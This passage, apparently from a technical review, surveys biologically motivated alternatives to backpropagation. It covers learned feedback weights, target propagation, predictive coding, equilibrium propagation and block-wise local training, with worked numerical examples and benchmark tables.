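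In the ImageNet runs, Lin and colleagues split each network into three modules and used ordinary backpropagation inside each one. Using more modules reduced accuracy. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-32 reached 85.4% with four modules and 81.5% with 16, compared with 92.2% for backpropagation through the whole network. The method also still relies on weight transport, because the modules and surrogates copy their own weights when they pass errors back. Its main benefit is parallel training. Even with the surrogates' extra computation, the estimated backward time was 4.4 times shorter than backpropagation's.

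### Learning the feedback weights

John Kolen and Jordan Pollack proposed in 1994 that the feedback weights should learn along with the forward ones. At every step, a forward weight W and its feedback weight B receive the same update u, and both shrink by a small fraction λ:

new W = (1 − λ) · W + u

new B = (1 − λ) · B + u

Subtracting the second line from the first removes u, so the difference between the weights shrinks by a fraction λ at every step, whatever the network is learning. In the small network, the forward weights (2, −1) and the feedback weights (1, 1) differ by (1, −2). With λ = 0.01, this difference falls to 37% of its initial size after 100 steps and to 0.7% after 500. The update u is the learning rate times the output's error signal times the activity of b1 or b2. Both signals are available where each connection ends.

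The rule's weakness is that both connections have to make exactly the same change. Gierlich, Baumbach and colleagues (2025) argued in *Weight transport through spike timing for robust local gradients* that the rule replaces the transport of weights with the transport of weight updates, because no two physical synapses respond identically. In their simulated network of seven neurons whose synapses responded unequally, the best value of λ was so small that the rule was practically off.

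Weight mirrors, which Akrout and colleagues introduced in 2019, learn the feedback weights from noise. If b1 and b2 feed an output through weights of 2 and −1, and fluctuate independently with a variance of 0.01, the output's covariance with b1 is 2 · 0.01 = 0.02 and its covariance with b2 is −0.01. A feedback connection that changes in proportion to this covariance therefore becomes proportional to the forward weight. Ikemoto's method recovers weights from noise in a similar way. According to Gierlich and colleagues, weight mirrors need linear units to copy the weights exactly, and a special circuit to keep noise from different neurons uncorrelated.

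### Reading a weight from spike timing

Gierlich and colleagues proposed Spike-based Alignment Learning, a rule for spiking neurons that needs no separate circuit. Suppose neurons i and j connect to each other and both fire somewhat randomly. If the synapse from i to j is stronger than the one back, j tends to fire sooner after i than i does after j. Both synapses are exposed to the same spikes, so this difference is available at each one.

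Under the rule, a synapse weakens when its sending neuron fires just before its receiving neuron and strengthens when the order is reversed. Spikes closer together in time have a larger effect. Suppose j fires 3 milliseconds after i, i fires 6 milliseconds after j, and the effect fades as e^(−t/10), with t in milliseconds. The synapse from i to j changes by −0.74 + 0.55 = −0.19 times the learning rate, and the synapse from j to i changes by +0.19 times the learning rate. The stronger synapse, from i to j, weakens and the weaker one strengthens. If only the feedback synapse uses the rule, its strength moves towards that of the forward synapse without affecting forward learning.

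Gierlich and colleagues proved that equal weights are a stable resting point if neurons with equal weights produce mirror-image timing. This is exactly true when each spike has a constant effect for a fixed time. With more realistic effects and neurons that fire at different background rates, the weights settle near equality, within 10% on average for short pulses. Their signs always matched in the simulations. The rule also needs enough noise, because otherwise a weak synapse influences firing too little for its effect to show up in the timing.

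In a chain of two simulated neurons, fixed random feedback had the wrong sign in about half of the runs and sometimes drove the forward weights away from their correct values. Spike-based Alignment Learning corrected the sign and learned as well as feedback copied from the forward weights. The researchers also tested a network with two convolutional and three fully connected layers on CIFAR-10, Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). One of the rules they compared, from *Spike-based causal inference for weight alignment* (2019), estimates a neuron's effect on later neurons from the jump in its output at the firing threshold. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

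| Feedback weights | CIFAR-10 | Fashion-MNIST | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied (backpropagation) | 83.8 | 92.1 | 93.5 |
| Spike-based Alignment Learning | 79.6 | 91.5 | 91.5 |
| Kolen-Pollack | 78.7 | 90.8 | 90.9 |
| Spike-based causal inference | 78.7 | 91.5 | 89.2 |
| Fixed random | 69.5 | 90.0 | 84.0 |

The forward network did not spike, but a separate spiking network learned the feedback weights for the fully connected layers before each pass through the images. The convolutional layers used fixed random feedback, so even perfect alignment in the fully connected layers could not have fully matched backpropagation. In the University of Bern release *Novel learning mechanism for brain-inspired networks* (2026), Mihai Petrovici, who led the work, said the team aimed to understand learning from local information, not to replace backpropagation on ordinary computers.

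### A feedback circuit that assembles itself

Even a rule that learns its feedback weights usually assumes that the wiring is already correct. The error signal meant for b1 has to reach b1 and no other unit, which requires a one-to-one match between the forward and feedback pathways. Liao, Ziyin and colleagues (2024) removed this assumption in *How Biological Synapses Self-Assemble Gradient Learning*, published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences in October 2026. They call the general problem Self-Assembling Learning, which is unrelated to Spike-based Alignment Learning despite having the same abbreviation.

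Liao and colleagues' circuit, the Self-Assembling Motif, has a forward stream and a feedback stream, which can have different numbers of neurons. Four sets of connections link neighbouring layers: forward, feedback, and one set in each direction between the streams. All four start random and learn by the same kind of rule. A connection changes in proportion to the sending neuron's activity times the signal that the receiving neuron gets through its other set of connections, minus a small decay. The connections between the streams guide learning but do not drive the neurons they reach. Liao and colleagues assumed this division from the start, because strong connections in both directions would form loops that amplify their own activity.

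They proved that the two sets of connections between the streams come to mirror each other if they learn at the same rate. As in the Kolen-Pollack rule, both sets receive the same update, so decay removes the difference between them. They also proved that if the route through the feedback stream closely matches the route through the forward stream, the forward weights follow the gradient multiplied by a matrix H, apart from decay and a small error. H is the matrix of connections from the feedback stream to the forward stream multiplied by its own transpose (the same matrix with rows and columns exchanged).

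For example, if the connections into b1 and b2 are (1, 1) and (0, 1), H has rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). It converts the error signals (4, −2) into (6, 2), which are 45 degrees from the correct ones, although b2's signal has changed sign. A matrix of this form can never turn a signal by more than 90 degrees, because the dot product of the original and new signals is a sum of squares and so can't be negative.

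They did not prove that the two routes come to match. The mismatch usually shrank in successful runs, but in an example with four hidden layers it rose sharply in an early layer and training diverged. Ziyin, Chuang and Poggio (2025) described a related danger in *Heterosynaptic Circuits Are Universal Gradient Machines*. Their broader theory treats backpropagation, feedback alignment and the Kolen-Pollack rule as special cases. When one of a neuron's two sets of synapses settles, the signal it delivers is proportional to the gradient, possibly after multiplication by a matrix such as H, but the constant of proportionality can be positive or negative. Neurons with the wrong sign update in a direction that increases the loss, so learning also requires the neurons to agree in sign. Such circuits have the advantage of not needing slopes. Ziyin and colleagues trained units whose output rises in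 steps, where ordinary gradient descent can train only the last layer, and performance was close to optimal with steps as coarse as a quarter.

Liao and colleagues compared the Self-Assembling Motif with backpropagation on seven small-image datasets. It was more accurate on six, by 0.1 to 1.6 percentage points, and less accurate on the seventh, by 0.05 points. On CIFAR-10 it scored 51.9%, against 50.4% for backpropagation, 49.4% for weight mirrors, 48.2% for Kolen-Pollack and 47.9% for feedback alignment. When only the forward weights learned, accuracy was about 40%, no better than a linear model. The motif performed best when its feedback stream had five to eight times as many weights as its forward stream.

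These tests reveal little difference between the rules. The networks were fully connected, and fixed random feedback was only 2.5 points behind backpropagation on CIFAR-10. The gap was 14 points in the convolutional network that Gierlich and colleagues used, so a network of that kind would be a harder test for the self-assembling circuit.

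## Giving each layer a target state

The feedback rules in the previous section send each hidden unit an error signal. Another family of methods first works out a target state for each hidden layer, which is the activity the layer should have had, and then trains the layer to produce it. Something like the delta rule can do this training, as it would for an output layer.

In the small network, the second hidden layer has activities of 2 and 1, and the output is 3 instead of 1. The output would be right for any activities (b1, b2) with 2·b1 − b2 = 1, and the closest such pair to (2, 1) is (1.2, 1.4). The change from the actual activities is (−0.8, 0.4), which is −0.2 times the error signals of 4 and −2 from backpropagation. Both approaches therefore change this layer in the same direction, but they differ for the layer before it.

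### Target propagation

Target propagation finds a layer's target by running the next layer backwards. For the first hidden layer, this means finding the activities that would have produced (1.2, 1.4):

a1 + 0.5·a2 = 1.2

−a1 + a2 = 1.4

The solution is a1 = 0.33 and a2 = 1.73, a change of (−0.67, −0.27). Backpropagation would multiply (−0.8, 0.4) by the transpose of the weights instead of their inverse and get (−1.2, 0). The two directions are 22 degrees apart, and target propagation changes a2 even though its error signal is zero. For linear layers, the two methods always agree on direction only if the inverse of each layer's weights is proportional to their transpose, as it is for the orthogonal weights that Xiao and colleagues used in their 10,000-layer networks.

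Most layers have no exact inverse. For example, a layer that turns 1,000 activities into 10 gives the same output for many different inputs. Yoshua Bengio's 2014 version of target propagation therefore gives each layer a second set of weights that learns to reconstruct the layer's input from its output. The reconstruction objective is local, and the method avoids weight transport because these feedback weights are learned, not copied from the forward weights.

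An approximate inverse creates errors of its own. Suppose the learned inverse turns the actual activities (2, 1) into (1.1, 2.1) instead of (1, 2). Even if the output were correct, the first hidden layer would get a target that differs from its activity. Difference target propagation, which Dong-Hyun Lee, Bengio and colleagues introduced, subtracts this error:

target below = activity below + inverse(target) − inverse(activity)

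If the same learned inverse turns (1.2, 1.4) into (0.42, 1.82), the corrected target is (1, 2) + (0.42, 1.82) − (1.1, 2.1) = (0.32, 1.72). This is much closer to the exact answer of (0.33, 1.73) than the uncorrected (0.42, 1.82) is. The correction is zero when there is no error to correct.

Finding the targets takes one forward pass and one pass back through the inverses, plus training the inverses. But when all the layers learn at once, each learns to turn its actual input into its target, so each corrects the whole error and together they overshoot. If each of the three layers in the small network made the smallest weight change that fully met its target, the output would fall from 3 to −1.7 and the loss would rise from 2 to 3.6. Small steps avoid the overshoot, but they have not made the method competitive on harder images, as the tests by Bartunov and colleagues in the previous section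 showed.

### Predictive coding

Predictive coding lets the layers share the correction before any of them learns. It began as a theory of the visual cortex, and James Whittington and Rafal Bogacz turned it into a training method for ordinary networks in 2017. Each layer predicts the activity of the next one, using the usual weights and activation function. The network's energy is half the sum of all the squared prediction errors. One update has four steps:

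- Run the network forward. Every hidden activity then equals its prediction, so all the hidden errors are zero.
- Fix the output at the target.
- Let the hidden activities move in small steps that lower the energy, until they settle.
- Change each weight in proportion to the receiving unit's prediction error times its slope times the sending unit's settled activity.

In the small network, fixing the output at 1 creates an error of −2 there and an energy of 2. Settling spreads this error over all three layers and lowers the energy to 0.13.

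| Unit | Activity before | Settled activity | Prediction from the layer before | Prediction error | Backpropagation's error signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | −0.4 | 6 |
| a2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| b1 | 2 | 1.33 | 1.6 | −0.27 | 4 |
| b2 | 1 | 1.53 | 1.4 | 0.13 | −2 |
| y | 3 | 1 (fixed) | 1.13 | −0.13 | 2 |

The prediction errors are exactly −1/15 of the error signals from backpropagation, because an activity stops changing when its prediction error equals the next layer's errors passed back through the weights, which is backpropagation's backward rule. The weight updates still differ because they use the settled activities. The update to all eight weights is 11 degrees from the gradient descent update.

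The settled activities are also consistent with one another. If each layer learned to turn the previous layer's settled activity into its own, a new forward pass would give (0.6, 2), then (1.33, 1.53), then exactly 1. Target propagation's targets gave −1.7 because each layer's target didn't account for what the other layers were about to learn.

In predictive coding, each layer needs only its own errors and those of the next layer, but the errors return through the forward weights, so the method still needs weight transport or feedback weights that learn to match the forward ones. Settling also takes many steps, and each step takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass.

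### Equilibrium propagation

Benjamin Scellier and Bengio introduced a more general method in *Equilibrium Propagation* (2016). It applies to any system that settles to a low point of some energy, such as a circuit of resistors or a Hopfield network, whose units influence each other in both directions through equal weights. Training uses two phases:

- In the free phase, the input stays fixed while the system settles, and its state gives the output.
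- In the nudged phase, the system settles again after β times the loss has joined the energy, where β is a small number. This pulls the output slightly towards the target and disturbs the hidden units in turn.

The gradient for a weight is approximately the derivative of the energy with respect to that weight in the nudged phase minus the same derivative in the free phase, divided by β. In a Hopfield network, the weight between two units therefore changes in proportion to the product of their activities in the nudged phase minus the same product in the free phase. The nudged phase uses the same circuit as the free phase, whereas backpropagation needs a separate kind of computation. Scellier and Bengio trained networks with one to three hidden layers until they made no errors on the MNIST training images.

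As β approaches zero, the estimate approaches the exact gradient. When the network is recurrent and its input is constant, the changes in activity during the nudged phase also match the error signals of BPTT step by step, as *Sequence Learning Using Equilibrium Propagation* (2022) describes. A larger β adds bias. In the small network, with predictive coding's energy and β = 0.01, the estimate of the output's error signal is 2/(1 + 15·0.01) = 1.74 instead of 2. With β = −0.01, which nudges the output away from the target, the estimate is 2.35. The average of the two is 2.05, which is much closer to 2 because the largest parts of the two errors cancel.

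With this centred version, most systems need three settlings for each example, one free and two nudged. *Lock-in EP* (2026) proposes avoiding this by varying the nudge slowly back and forth during one long settling and measuring how strongly the state follows at that frequency. The nudge must be weak enough that all phases settle into the same valley of the energy, a condition that *Unifying Physical Backpropagation* (2026) sets out. If a nudge pushes the system into another valley, the difference between the phases no longer gives the gradient.

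### Equilibrium propagation on ImageNet

Until recently, the largest tests of equilibrium propagation used ImageNet pictures shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. *Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) applied it to a ten-layer convolutional network on the full-size images. The network used the energy of predictive coding, so the free phase was a single forward pass with no prediction errors, and only the nudged phases needed settling. The table gives the percentage of test images that the network got wrong. The top-5 measure counts an answer as right if the correct class is among the network's five best guesses.

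| Training | Top-1 error | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 32.35 | 12.20 |
| Equilibrium propagation, two nudges | 33.81 | 13.23 |
| Equilibrium propagation, one nudge of random sign | 34.73 | 14.02 |

The gap is small, and it was about the same in a version of the network with connections that skip layers. On four smaller datasets, a five-layer network did about as well with either method, whatever the loss function. Kerjan and colleagues concluded that the earlier difficulties probably came more from the physical systems researchers had simulated than from the learning rule. The result is weaker evidence of how well the method works in deeper networks. Backpropagation did worse with this network than with the much deeper ResNet-50 in the first section.

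The method doesn't save computation on a graphics processor. The best number of settling steps was about equal to the number of layers, which is enough for the disturbance at the output to reach the input. By that rule, training a ten-layer network with two nudges takes roughly 20 times as much computation as backpropagation. Researchers hope that a physical device would settle by itself, quickly and with little energy. They have trained such devices only at very small scales, and Kerjan and colleagues said it was unclear whether a predictive coding network could run efficiently on one.

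In simulation, *PotentialEP* (2026) uses equilibrium propagation to train models that generate images roughly the size of CIFAR images. The models' loss depends on the slope of the energy instead of on the state where the system settles, so the method has to be applied to a second energy whose settled state encodes that slope.

### Settling first to reduce interference

Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024) argued in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation* that these methods can learn better than backpropagation if the activities move a long way before the weights change. They named this principle prospective configuration, because the network first takes on the activity that it should have after learning. They thought weak nudges had hidden the advantage by making energy-based networks imitate backpropagation. Methods that only did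 so would interest hardware designers and neuroscientists but would not learn any better.

Song and colleagues use the example of a bear to explain a side effect of backpropagation that they call interference. The bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because of an ear injury. Backpropagation lowers the weights on the path from sight to sound. Some of those weights also lie on the path from sight to smell, so the bear now expects the smell of salmon less strongly, although that prediction was right.

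*Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (Oliviers, Lominadze and Bogacz, 2026) uses a version we can work by hand. One input of 1 feeds one hidden unit, which feeds two outputs. All the weights are 1 and there are no activation functions, so both outputs are 1. The targets are −1 for the first output and 1 for the second.

Backpropagation gives the outputs error signals of 2 and 0 and the hidden unit an error signal of 2. It lowers the weight into the hidden unit and the weight to the first output. For a small step, these changes also lower the second output, which was already correct, by half as much as the first.

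Under predictive coding, the hidden unit settles at ⅓. The first output's prediction error is then −1 − ⅓ = −4/3, and the second output also has an error, 1 − ⅓ = ⅔. The weight to the second output therefore rises, which partly makes up for the lower weight into the hidden unit. The second output now falls 40% as much as the first, a modest improvement at this step.

Song and colleagues measured interference using target alignment, the cosine of the angle between the change in the output and the change that would correct it. This differs from the alignment angle, which compares weight updates. In randomly generated networks, target alignment fell with depth under backpropagation and stayed much higher under predictive coding. When a 15-layer network learned to classify images, its test error fell faster with predictive coding, even with the learning rate tuned separately for each method.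 The advantage grew with depth. They also reported better results when the network updated after every example, had few examples, had to learn several tasks in turn or learned from rewards. The principle also reproduced patterns they found in experiments on people and rats.

Oliviers and colleagues explained the effect for networks without activation functions. Backpropagation changes the output by the output error multiplied by a matrix that depends on the weights, which turns the change away from the direction of the error. Settling first multiplies the error by the inverse of nearly the same matrix. If the product of the settled and original activities is about the same in every layer, the two matrices cancel and the output moves straight towards its target. In the bear-like example, these products are 1 for the input and ⅓ for the hidden unit. Tripling the learning rate of the two output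 weights makes up for the difference, and the second output then does not change. The theory predicts the largest advantage over backpropagation in deep or narrow networks and in networks that have already trained for a while.

### Objections to prospective configuration

The theory also shows that the advantage shrinks as batches grow. Standard predictive coding cannot reduce interference between examples in a batch, so its target alignment falls with larger batches. Oliviers and colleagues could remove this interference by rescaling each layer's update with a matrix computed from the whole batch. The corrected rule amounts to natural gradient descent, an established method that adjusts each step for how the weights interact. However, they described such rescaling as biologically implausible. They also noted that earlier evidence for the benefits came mostly from small models. Their own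 tests used linear networks and small networks trained to reproduce images.

Other researchers have had trouble finding the advantage. Innocenti (2025) wrote in *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* that the benefits "have not been consistently observed". In *ePC*, Goemaere, Oliviers and colleagues (2025) tuned predictive coding for standard image classification and found that the best settings consistently made it approximate backpropagation.

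The ImageNet results support the same conclusion. Kerjan and colleagues compared weak nudging with moving the output partway to the target and holding it there, as predictive coding usually does. The two did equally well on CIFAR-100, but nudging did much better on the 32-by-32 version of ImageNet, provided it used a suitable loss and did not rely only on nudges towards the target. Settling has therefore had its largest successes when it copies backpropagation's gradient, while the evidence that it can learn better than backpropagation comes from smaller tests with strong teaching signals. Backpropagation also works best on large batches of shuffled images, so these results do not contradict Song and colleagues' findings on learning from one example at a time. A brain might use either regime, and the circuit model in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*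 has an adjustable nudging strength that moves it between the two.

### Why the signal fades while the network settles

Predictive coding gets worse as networks get deeper, even when backpropagation does not. Goemaere and colleagues traced this to the settling steps. Suppose each step in the small network moves the activities by 0.1 times the slope of the energy. The first step moves b1 by −0.4 and b2 by 0.2 but leaves the first hidden layer unchanged. The second step moves a1 by only −0.06, although its error signal is the largest in the network. The first signal to reach a layer is multiplied by another 0.1 for each layer further back.

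Standard 32-bit arithmetic ignores a number smaller than about a hundred-millionth of the one it is added to. With step sizes between 0.01 and 0.1, the signal falls below that limit after four to eight layers. The early layers don't change until the signal has built up, and they learn nothing if settling stops before that. In a 20-layer network, the signal took nearly 100 steps to reach the first layer, and deep networks with activation functions needed more than 100,000 steps to settle properly.

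Goemaere and colleagues solved this by adjusting the prediction errors instead of the activities. Each step runs the network forward, adding the current error at every layer, then uses reverse-mode differentiation to find how the energy changes with each error. The signal reaches every layer at full strength on the first step, and the network settles to the same state more than 100 times faster. The table gives the percentage of CIFAR-10 images classified correctly. The 53.7% comes from an earlier benchmark because standard predictive coding was unstable when they ran it on that network.

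| Network | Standard predictive coding | Error-based version | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-layer convolutional | 86.7 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
| 9-layer convolutional | 76.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 53.7 | 92.2 | 92.4 |

The repair gives up the local computation that made predictive coding attractive as a model of the brain, since every settling step contains a complete backward pass. If the errors start at zero, the first step gives each layer its error signal from backpropagation. Goemaere and colleagues present the method as a fast way to simulate what a physical device would do. The errors can also grow out of control in deep networks. Kinman (2026), in *Error-Based Bidirectional Predictive Coding Enables Deep, 4-Bit Predictive Coding Networks*, had to limit the size of their gradients to keep training stable.

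Qi, Forasassi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks*, still updated the activities during settling, but combined three changes. They multiplied a layer's error by a large factor when the signal first arrived, which cancels the shrinkage from the small step size. They changed the weight update to move a layer's original prediction towards its settled activity, much as in target propagation. They also froze the batch normalisation statistics during settling.

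With the first two changes, a ten-layer convolutional network reached 92.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with 72.8% for standard predictive coding and 92.2% for backpropagation. The hardest test was a 15-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 small images in 200 classes. All three changes together gave 53.0%, against 53.2% for backpropagation and 22.9% for standard predictive coding. No single change came close to that, and the first one alone, without the batch normalisation change, scored 18.4%, below the standard method. The early layers still had far smaller errors than the late ones, and Qi and colleagues did not know exactly why. Their weight update also requires each layer to store its original prediction until settling ends.

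### Networks of 128 layers

So far, networks deeper than 15 layers have been trained this way only on simpler tasks. In *μPC*, Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained fully connected residual networks of up to 128 layers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. They changed only the scale of the weights, dividing each residual block's output by the square root of the product of the network's width and depth, so that activities neither vanish nor explode on the forward pass. The deepest networks reached about 98% accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the images and about 89% on Fashion-MNIST in fewer than 15. Learning rates tuned on an 8-layer network also worked at 128 layers, which avoids a new search at the greater depth. Settling took as many steps as there were hidden layers.

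Innocenti and colleagues proved that in linear residual networks much wider than they are deep, the energy after settling equals the ordinary loss, so the method becomes backpropagation. At the start of training, the two quantities matched closely once the width was about 32 times the depth. Their 128-layer networks were only four times as wide as they were deep, and the match broke down during training, so the proof does not explain why those networks succeeded. *On the Infinite Width and Depth Limits of Predictive Coding Networks* (2026) proves that the ways of scaling weights and learning rates that keep very wide networks stable are the same for predictive coding and backpropagation.

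Mohammadi and Ororbia (2026), in *Error Highways*, doubted that the middle layers of these networks learn much. In a 64-layer network trained this way, the error needed thousands of settling steps to reach the early layers, far more than the network gets in practice. They argued that the residual connections carry a copy of the input to the last layers, which can then classify digits with little help from the rest. Innocenti and colleagues had found that a single settling step gave worse results, increasingly so with depth, which shows that settling contributes something but not that every layer learns. Comparing against a network whose residual blocks stay random, as Hao and colleagues did for feedback rules, would test this directly.

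Mohammadi and Ororbia removed the residual connections, so the only route from input to output passes through every layer. They then added fixed random feedback weights that carry the output error directly to the hidden layers at every settling step, as direct feedback alignment does in a single pass. The rest of predictive coding stayed the same, apart from a normalisation step in the forward pass, which their control network also had. Each hidden layer had 128 units. The figures are percentages of MNIST digits classified correctly.

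| Layers | Predictive coding | With error highways | Backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 97.8 | 97.8 | 98.0 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 96.4 | 97.8 |
| 32 | 13.4 | 95.6 | 97.1 |
| 128 | 12.8 | 95.8 | 95.0 |

Without the added feedback, networks with 32 or more layers performed near chance, so the feedback must have trained the layers in between. A 32-layer network still reached 94.9% accuracy when only every second layer received feedback, and 90.3% when only every eighth did. On Fashion-MNIST, the 128-layer network reached 82.1%, compared with 85.6% for backpropagation.

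None of the 128-layer networks in the table beat the 4-layer ones, whichever method trained them. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST therefore test whether credit can cross 128 layers, but testing whether it builds useful features in those layers would require a task that needs that depth.

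## Training each block on its own objective

The methods in the previous sections all send something from the output back to the hidden layers, even if it is only one number. Local training is meant to avoid this. It divides a network into blocks of one or more layers, gives each block a local objective (a loss computed from that block's own activity) and stops the gradient at every boundary between blocks. Backpropagation may still run inside a block. Each block can update its weights and discard its activities without waiting for later blocks, which ends update locking. But a block gets no information about how its output affects the layers after it.

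### Readouts, goodness and predicted errors

Greedy block-wise training gives each block a readout, a small extra network that is trained to predict the final target from the block's activity. The readout's loss trains both the readout and the block. Only the last block trains on the network's real output, and engineers discard the other readouts after training.

Suppose we split the small network into two blocks, the first hidden layer and everything after it, and the first block's readout has weights of 1 and 0.5. The readout outputs 1·1 + 0.5·2 = 2, which is too high by 1, so a1 and a2 receive error signals of 1 and 0.5. Backpropagation would give them 6 and 0. The readout's signal for a2 isn't 0 because it is computed without the later weights, through which a2's two effects cancel.

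Training each block on its own objective goes back to Ivakhnenko and Lapa in 1965. *Greedy Layerwise Learning Can Scale to ImageNet* (2018) trained one hidden layer after another and matched AlexNet's accuracy. In *Decoupled Greedy Learning of CNNs* (2019), Belilovsky, Eickenberg and Oyallon trained all the blocks at the same time and found that this could give better results on new images than training them in sequence.

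Hinton's Forward-Forward algorithm (2022) replaces the learned readout with a fixed one. Each layer has a goodness, such as the sum of its squared activities. The network processes positive examples, such as a digit with its correct label attached, and negative examples, such as the same digit with a wrong label. Every layer learns to push its goodness above a threshold θ for positive examples and below it for negative ones:

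loss for a positive example = −log σ(goodness − θ)

loss for a negative example = −log σ(θ − goodness)

Here σ is the logistic function. The first hidden layer of the small network has a goodness of 1² + 2² = 5. With θ = 4, the error signals for a1 and a2 are about −0.54 and −1.08 on a positive example, and 1.46 and 2.92 on a negative one. Both pairs have the same 1:2 ratio as the activities, so an example can only strengthen or weaken the pattern the layer already produces. *Energy-Efficient Supervised Learning with a Binary Stochastic Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) explains that the method in effect fits a sequence of networks with one hidden layer each, and that the fixed output weights remove the need for weight transport.

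Synthetic gradients are a compromise between local training and backpropagation. Jaderberg and colleagues attached a small model that predicts a block's error signal from its activity, so the block can update immediately. The predictor then learns from a better estimate that arrives later, which can be computed from the next layer's predicted error signal. For example, if the predictor for b1 and b2 gives 3 and −1, one step of the backward rule gives a1 and a2 signals of 4 and 0.5, and the first layer's predictor learns to produce those. Temporal-difference learning passes value estimates back from later situations to earlier ones in the same way.

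| Method | What a block learns from | What later blocks send back |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy training | the target, through its own readout | nothing |
| Forward-Forward | whether the example is positive or negative | nothing |
| Synthetic gradients | a predicted error signal | a delayed error signal that trains the predictor |

A network with six fully connected layers trained on MNIST using synthetic gradients had an error rate of 4.3%, compared with 1.8% for backpropagation and 21.4% when the hidden layers received no gradient. A predictor that receives only a layer's activity can at best learn the error signal averaged over the labels the example might have. When Jaderberg and colleagues also gave the predictor the label, the error fell to 1.6%, and a 21-layer network reached 2%. In one network, the predicted signals were on average only slightly aligned with the true ones, but the network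 still learned to classify.

The method also helps recurrent networks that run backpropagation through time on short windows. At the end of each window, a predicted error signal replaces the one from later steps that the window cuts off. An LSTM trained on three-step windows learned a copying task that spanned 33 steps with the prediction and 5 steps without it. Czarnecki, Świrszcz and colleagues (2017) proved in *Understanding Synthetic Gradients and Decoupled Neural Interfaces* that the method converges for linear networks, but found that it produces very different hidden-layer activity from backpropagation.

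### Why isolation should have a price

In *Revisiting Locally Supervised Learning*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2021) split a 32-layer residual network into equal blocks and trained each one greedily on CIFAR-10.

| Blocks | 1 (end-to-end training) | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error (%) | 7.37 | 10.30 | 16.07 | 21.19 | 24.59 |

A linear classifier was much more accurate on the activity of the early blocks than on the same layers of the end-to-end network, but its accuracy rose only slightly in the later blocks. To find out why, Wang and colleagues trained one extra network to reconstruct the image from each layer's activity and another to predict the image's class. Under end-to-end training, information about the class stayed constant through the layers while information about the image declined gradually. Under greedy training, both dropped sharply in the first few blocks.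 These measurements include only what the extra networks could recover, so some of the missing information may still have been present.

A greedily trained block can discard information that later blocks need. Suppose there are three inputs, each 0 or 1. The target is the XOR of the first two, and the third matches the target 80% of the time. The first block can pass on only two weighted sums of the inputs. If it passes on the first two inputs, the second block can compute their XOR and always be right. But a linear readout on the first block gains nothing from those inputs, because neither is correlated with the target. The readout does best using the third input alone, and a second block that receives only that input cannot exceed 80% accuracy.

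Wang and colleagues therefore added a second term to each block's loss, which rewards the block for keeping enough information to reconstruct the image. This brought accuracy close to that of end-to-end training while using at most 40% of the memory.

Even a block that keeps all the information may learn the wrong features. Allen-Zhu and Li (2020), in *Backward Feature Correction*, gave the example of a network learning this function:

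x1⁴ + 2·x2⁴ + 0.1·(x1⁴ + 2·x2⁴ + x3²)²

Ideally, the early layers would compute x1⁴ + 2·x2⁴ and the later layers would use the result to build the last term. But early layers trained alone fit as much of the whole function as they can, so they may learn (x1² + √0.1·x3²)² + 2·x2⁴ instead, which mixes x3 into a feature that should depend only on x1. If the later layers train at the same time, they gradually learn the last term. Using x3 in the early layers then no longer reduces the error, and gradient descent removes it. Allen-Zhu and Li call this backward feature correction.

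In one experiment, AlexNet's first layer trained alone until its features stopped improving. When all the layers then trained together, the first layer's features improved again. Moderately wide image networks trained one layer at a time stopped gaining accuracy after the third layer.

They proved that joint training efficiently learns a class of functions like the one above, and that several methods without a hierarchy, including two-layer networks, cannot. They believe layer-by-layer training also fails, but did not prove it. They excluded training with deep auxiliary networks, because the extra layers can do some of the correcting.

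### Two blocks or four in a language model

These arguments suggest different remedies. If blocks discard information, their objective should reward them for keeping more of it. If they learn the wrong features, a deeper readout should help by standing in for the missing layers. Moon, Zaheer and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Local Learning for Language Model Pretraining*, tried both on transformers with 125 and 400 million weights. The simplest readout was a small feedforward network. A stronger one added a transformer layer, and a third version also had to predict the token after next, at the first block only. The table shows how much each version's loss on new text exceeded that of end-to-end training, in nats (units of the natural logarithm) per token.

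| Model and number of blocks | Feedforward readout | Transformer readout | Transformer readout, two tokens at first block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million, 2 blocks | 0.046 | 0.028 | 0.017 |
| 125 million, 4 blocks | 0.132 | 0.078 | 0.074 |
| 400 million, 2 blocks | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.027 |
| 400 million, 4 blocks | 0.112 | 0.075 | 0.062 |

A gap of 0.062 means the model gives the correct token about 6% less probability on average. With every readout, the gap more than doubled from two blocks to four. The larger model had a smaller gap with four blocks.

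The deeper readout closed 22% to 41% of the gap. Predicting two tokens helped at the first block, but when Moon and colleagues required it of every block, the four-block gap at 400 million weights rose from 0.075 to 0.086. They suggested that the harder target preserves information early in the network that many later layers can use, but competes with the real task near the output.

Moon and colleagues also saw the pattern that Wang and colleagues had found in images. In a four-block model, the first block's local loss was already close to the whole network's, and later blocks barely improved on it. This fits the idea that blocks discard useful information, but does not prove it.

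Objectives that ignore the next token can fail badly. In one test, a block had to pick out its own future activity from alternatives. It learned to solve the task using each token's position, and the final loss stalled at about 7.25, versus about 2.9 for blocks that predicted tokens. Drawing the alternatives from the same position in other documents and adding next-token prediction prevented this collapse. But the block then learned to recognise the document, and the gap was 0.154 nats with only two blocks.

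### One readout shared by all blocks

A language model's readout ends in a large table of weights with one row for each token in the vocabulary. Normally each block learns its own table, but *SOLO* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives every block a read-only copy of the final block's table from the previous training step. Each block still has its own loss and its own two transformer layers before the table. Its gradient passes through the copy without changing it.

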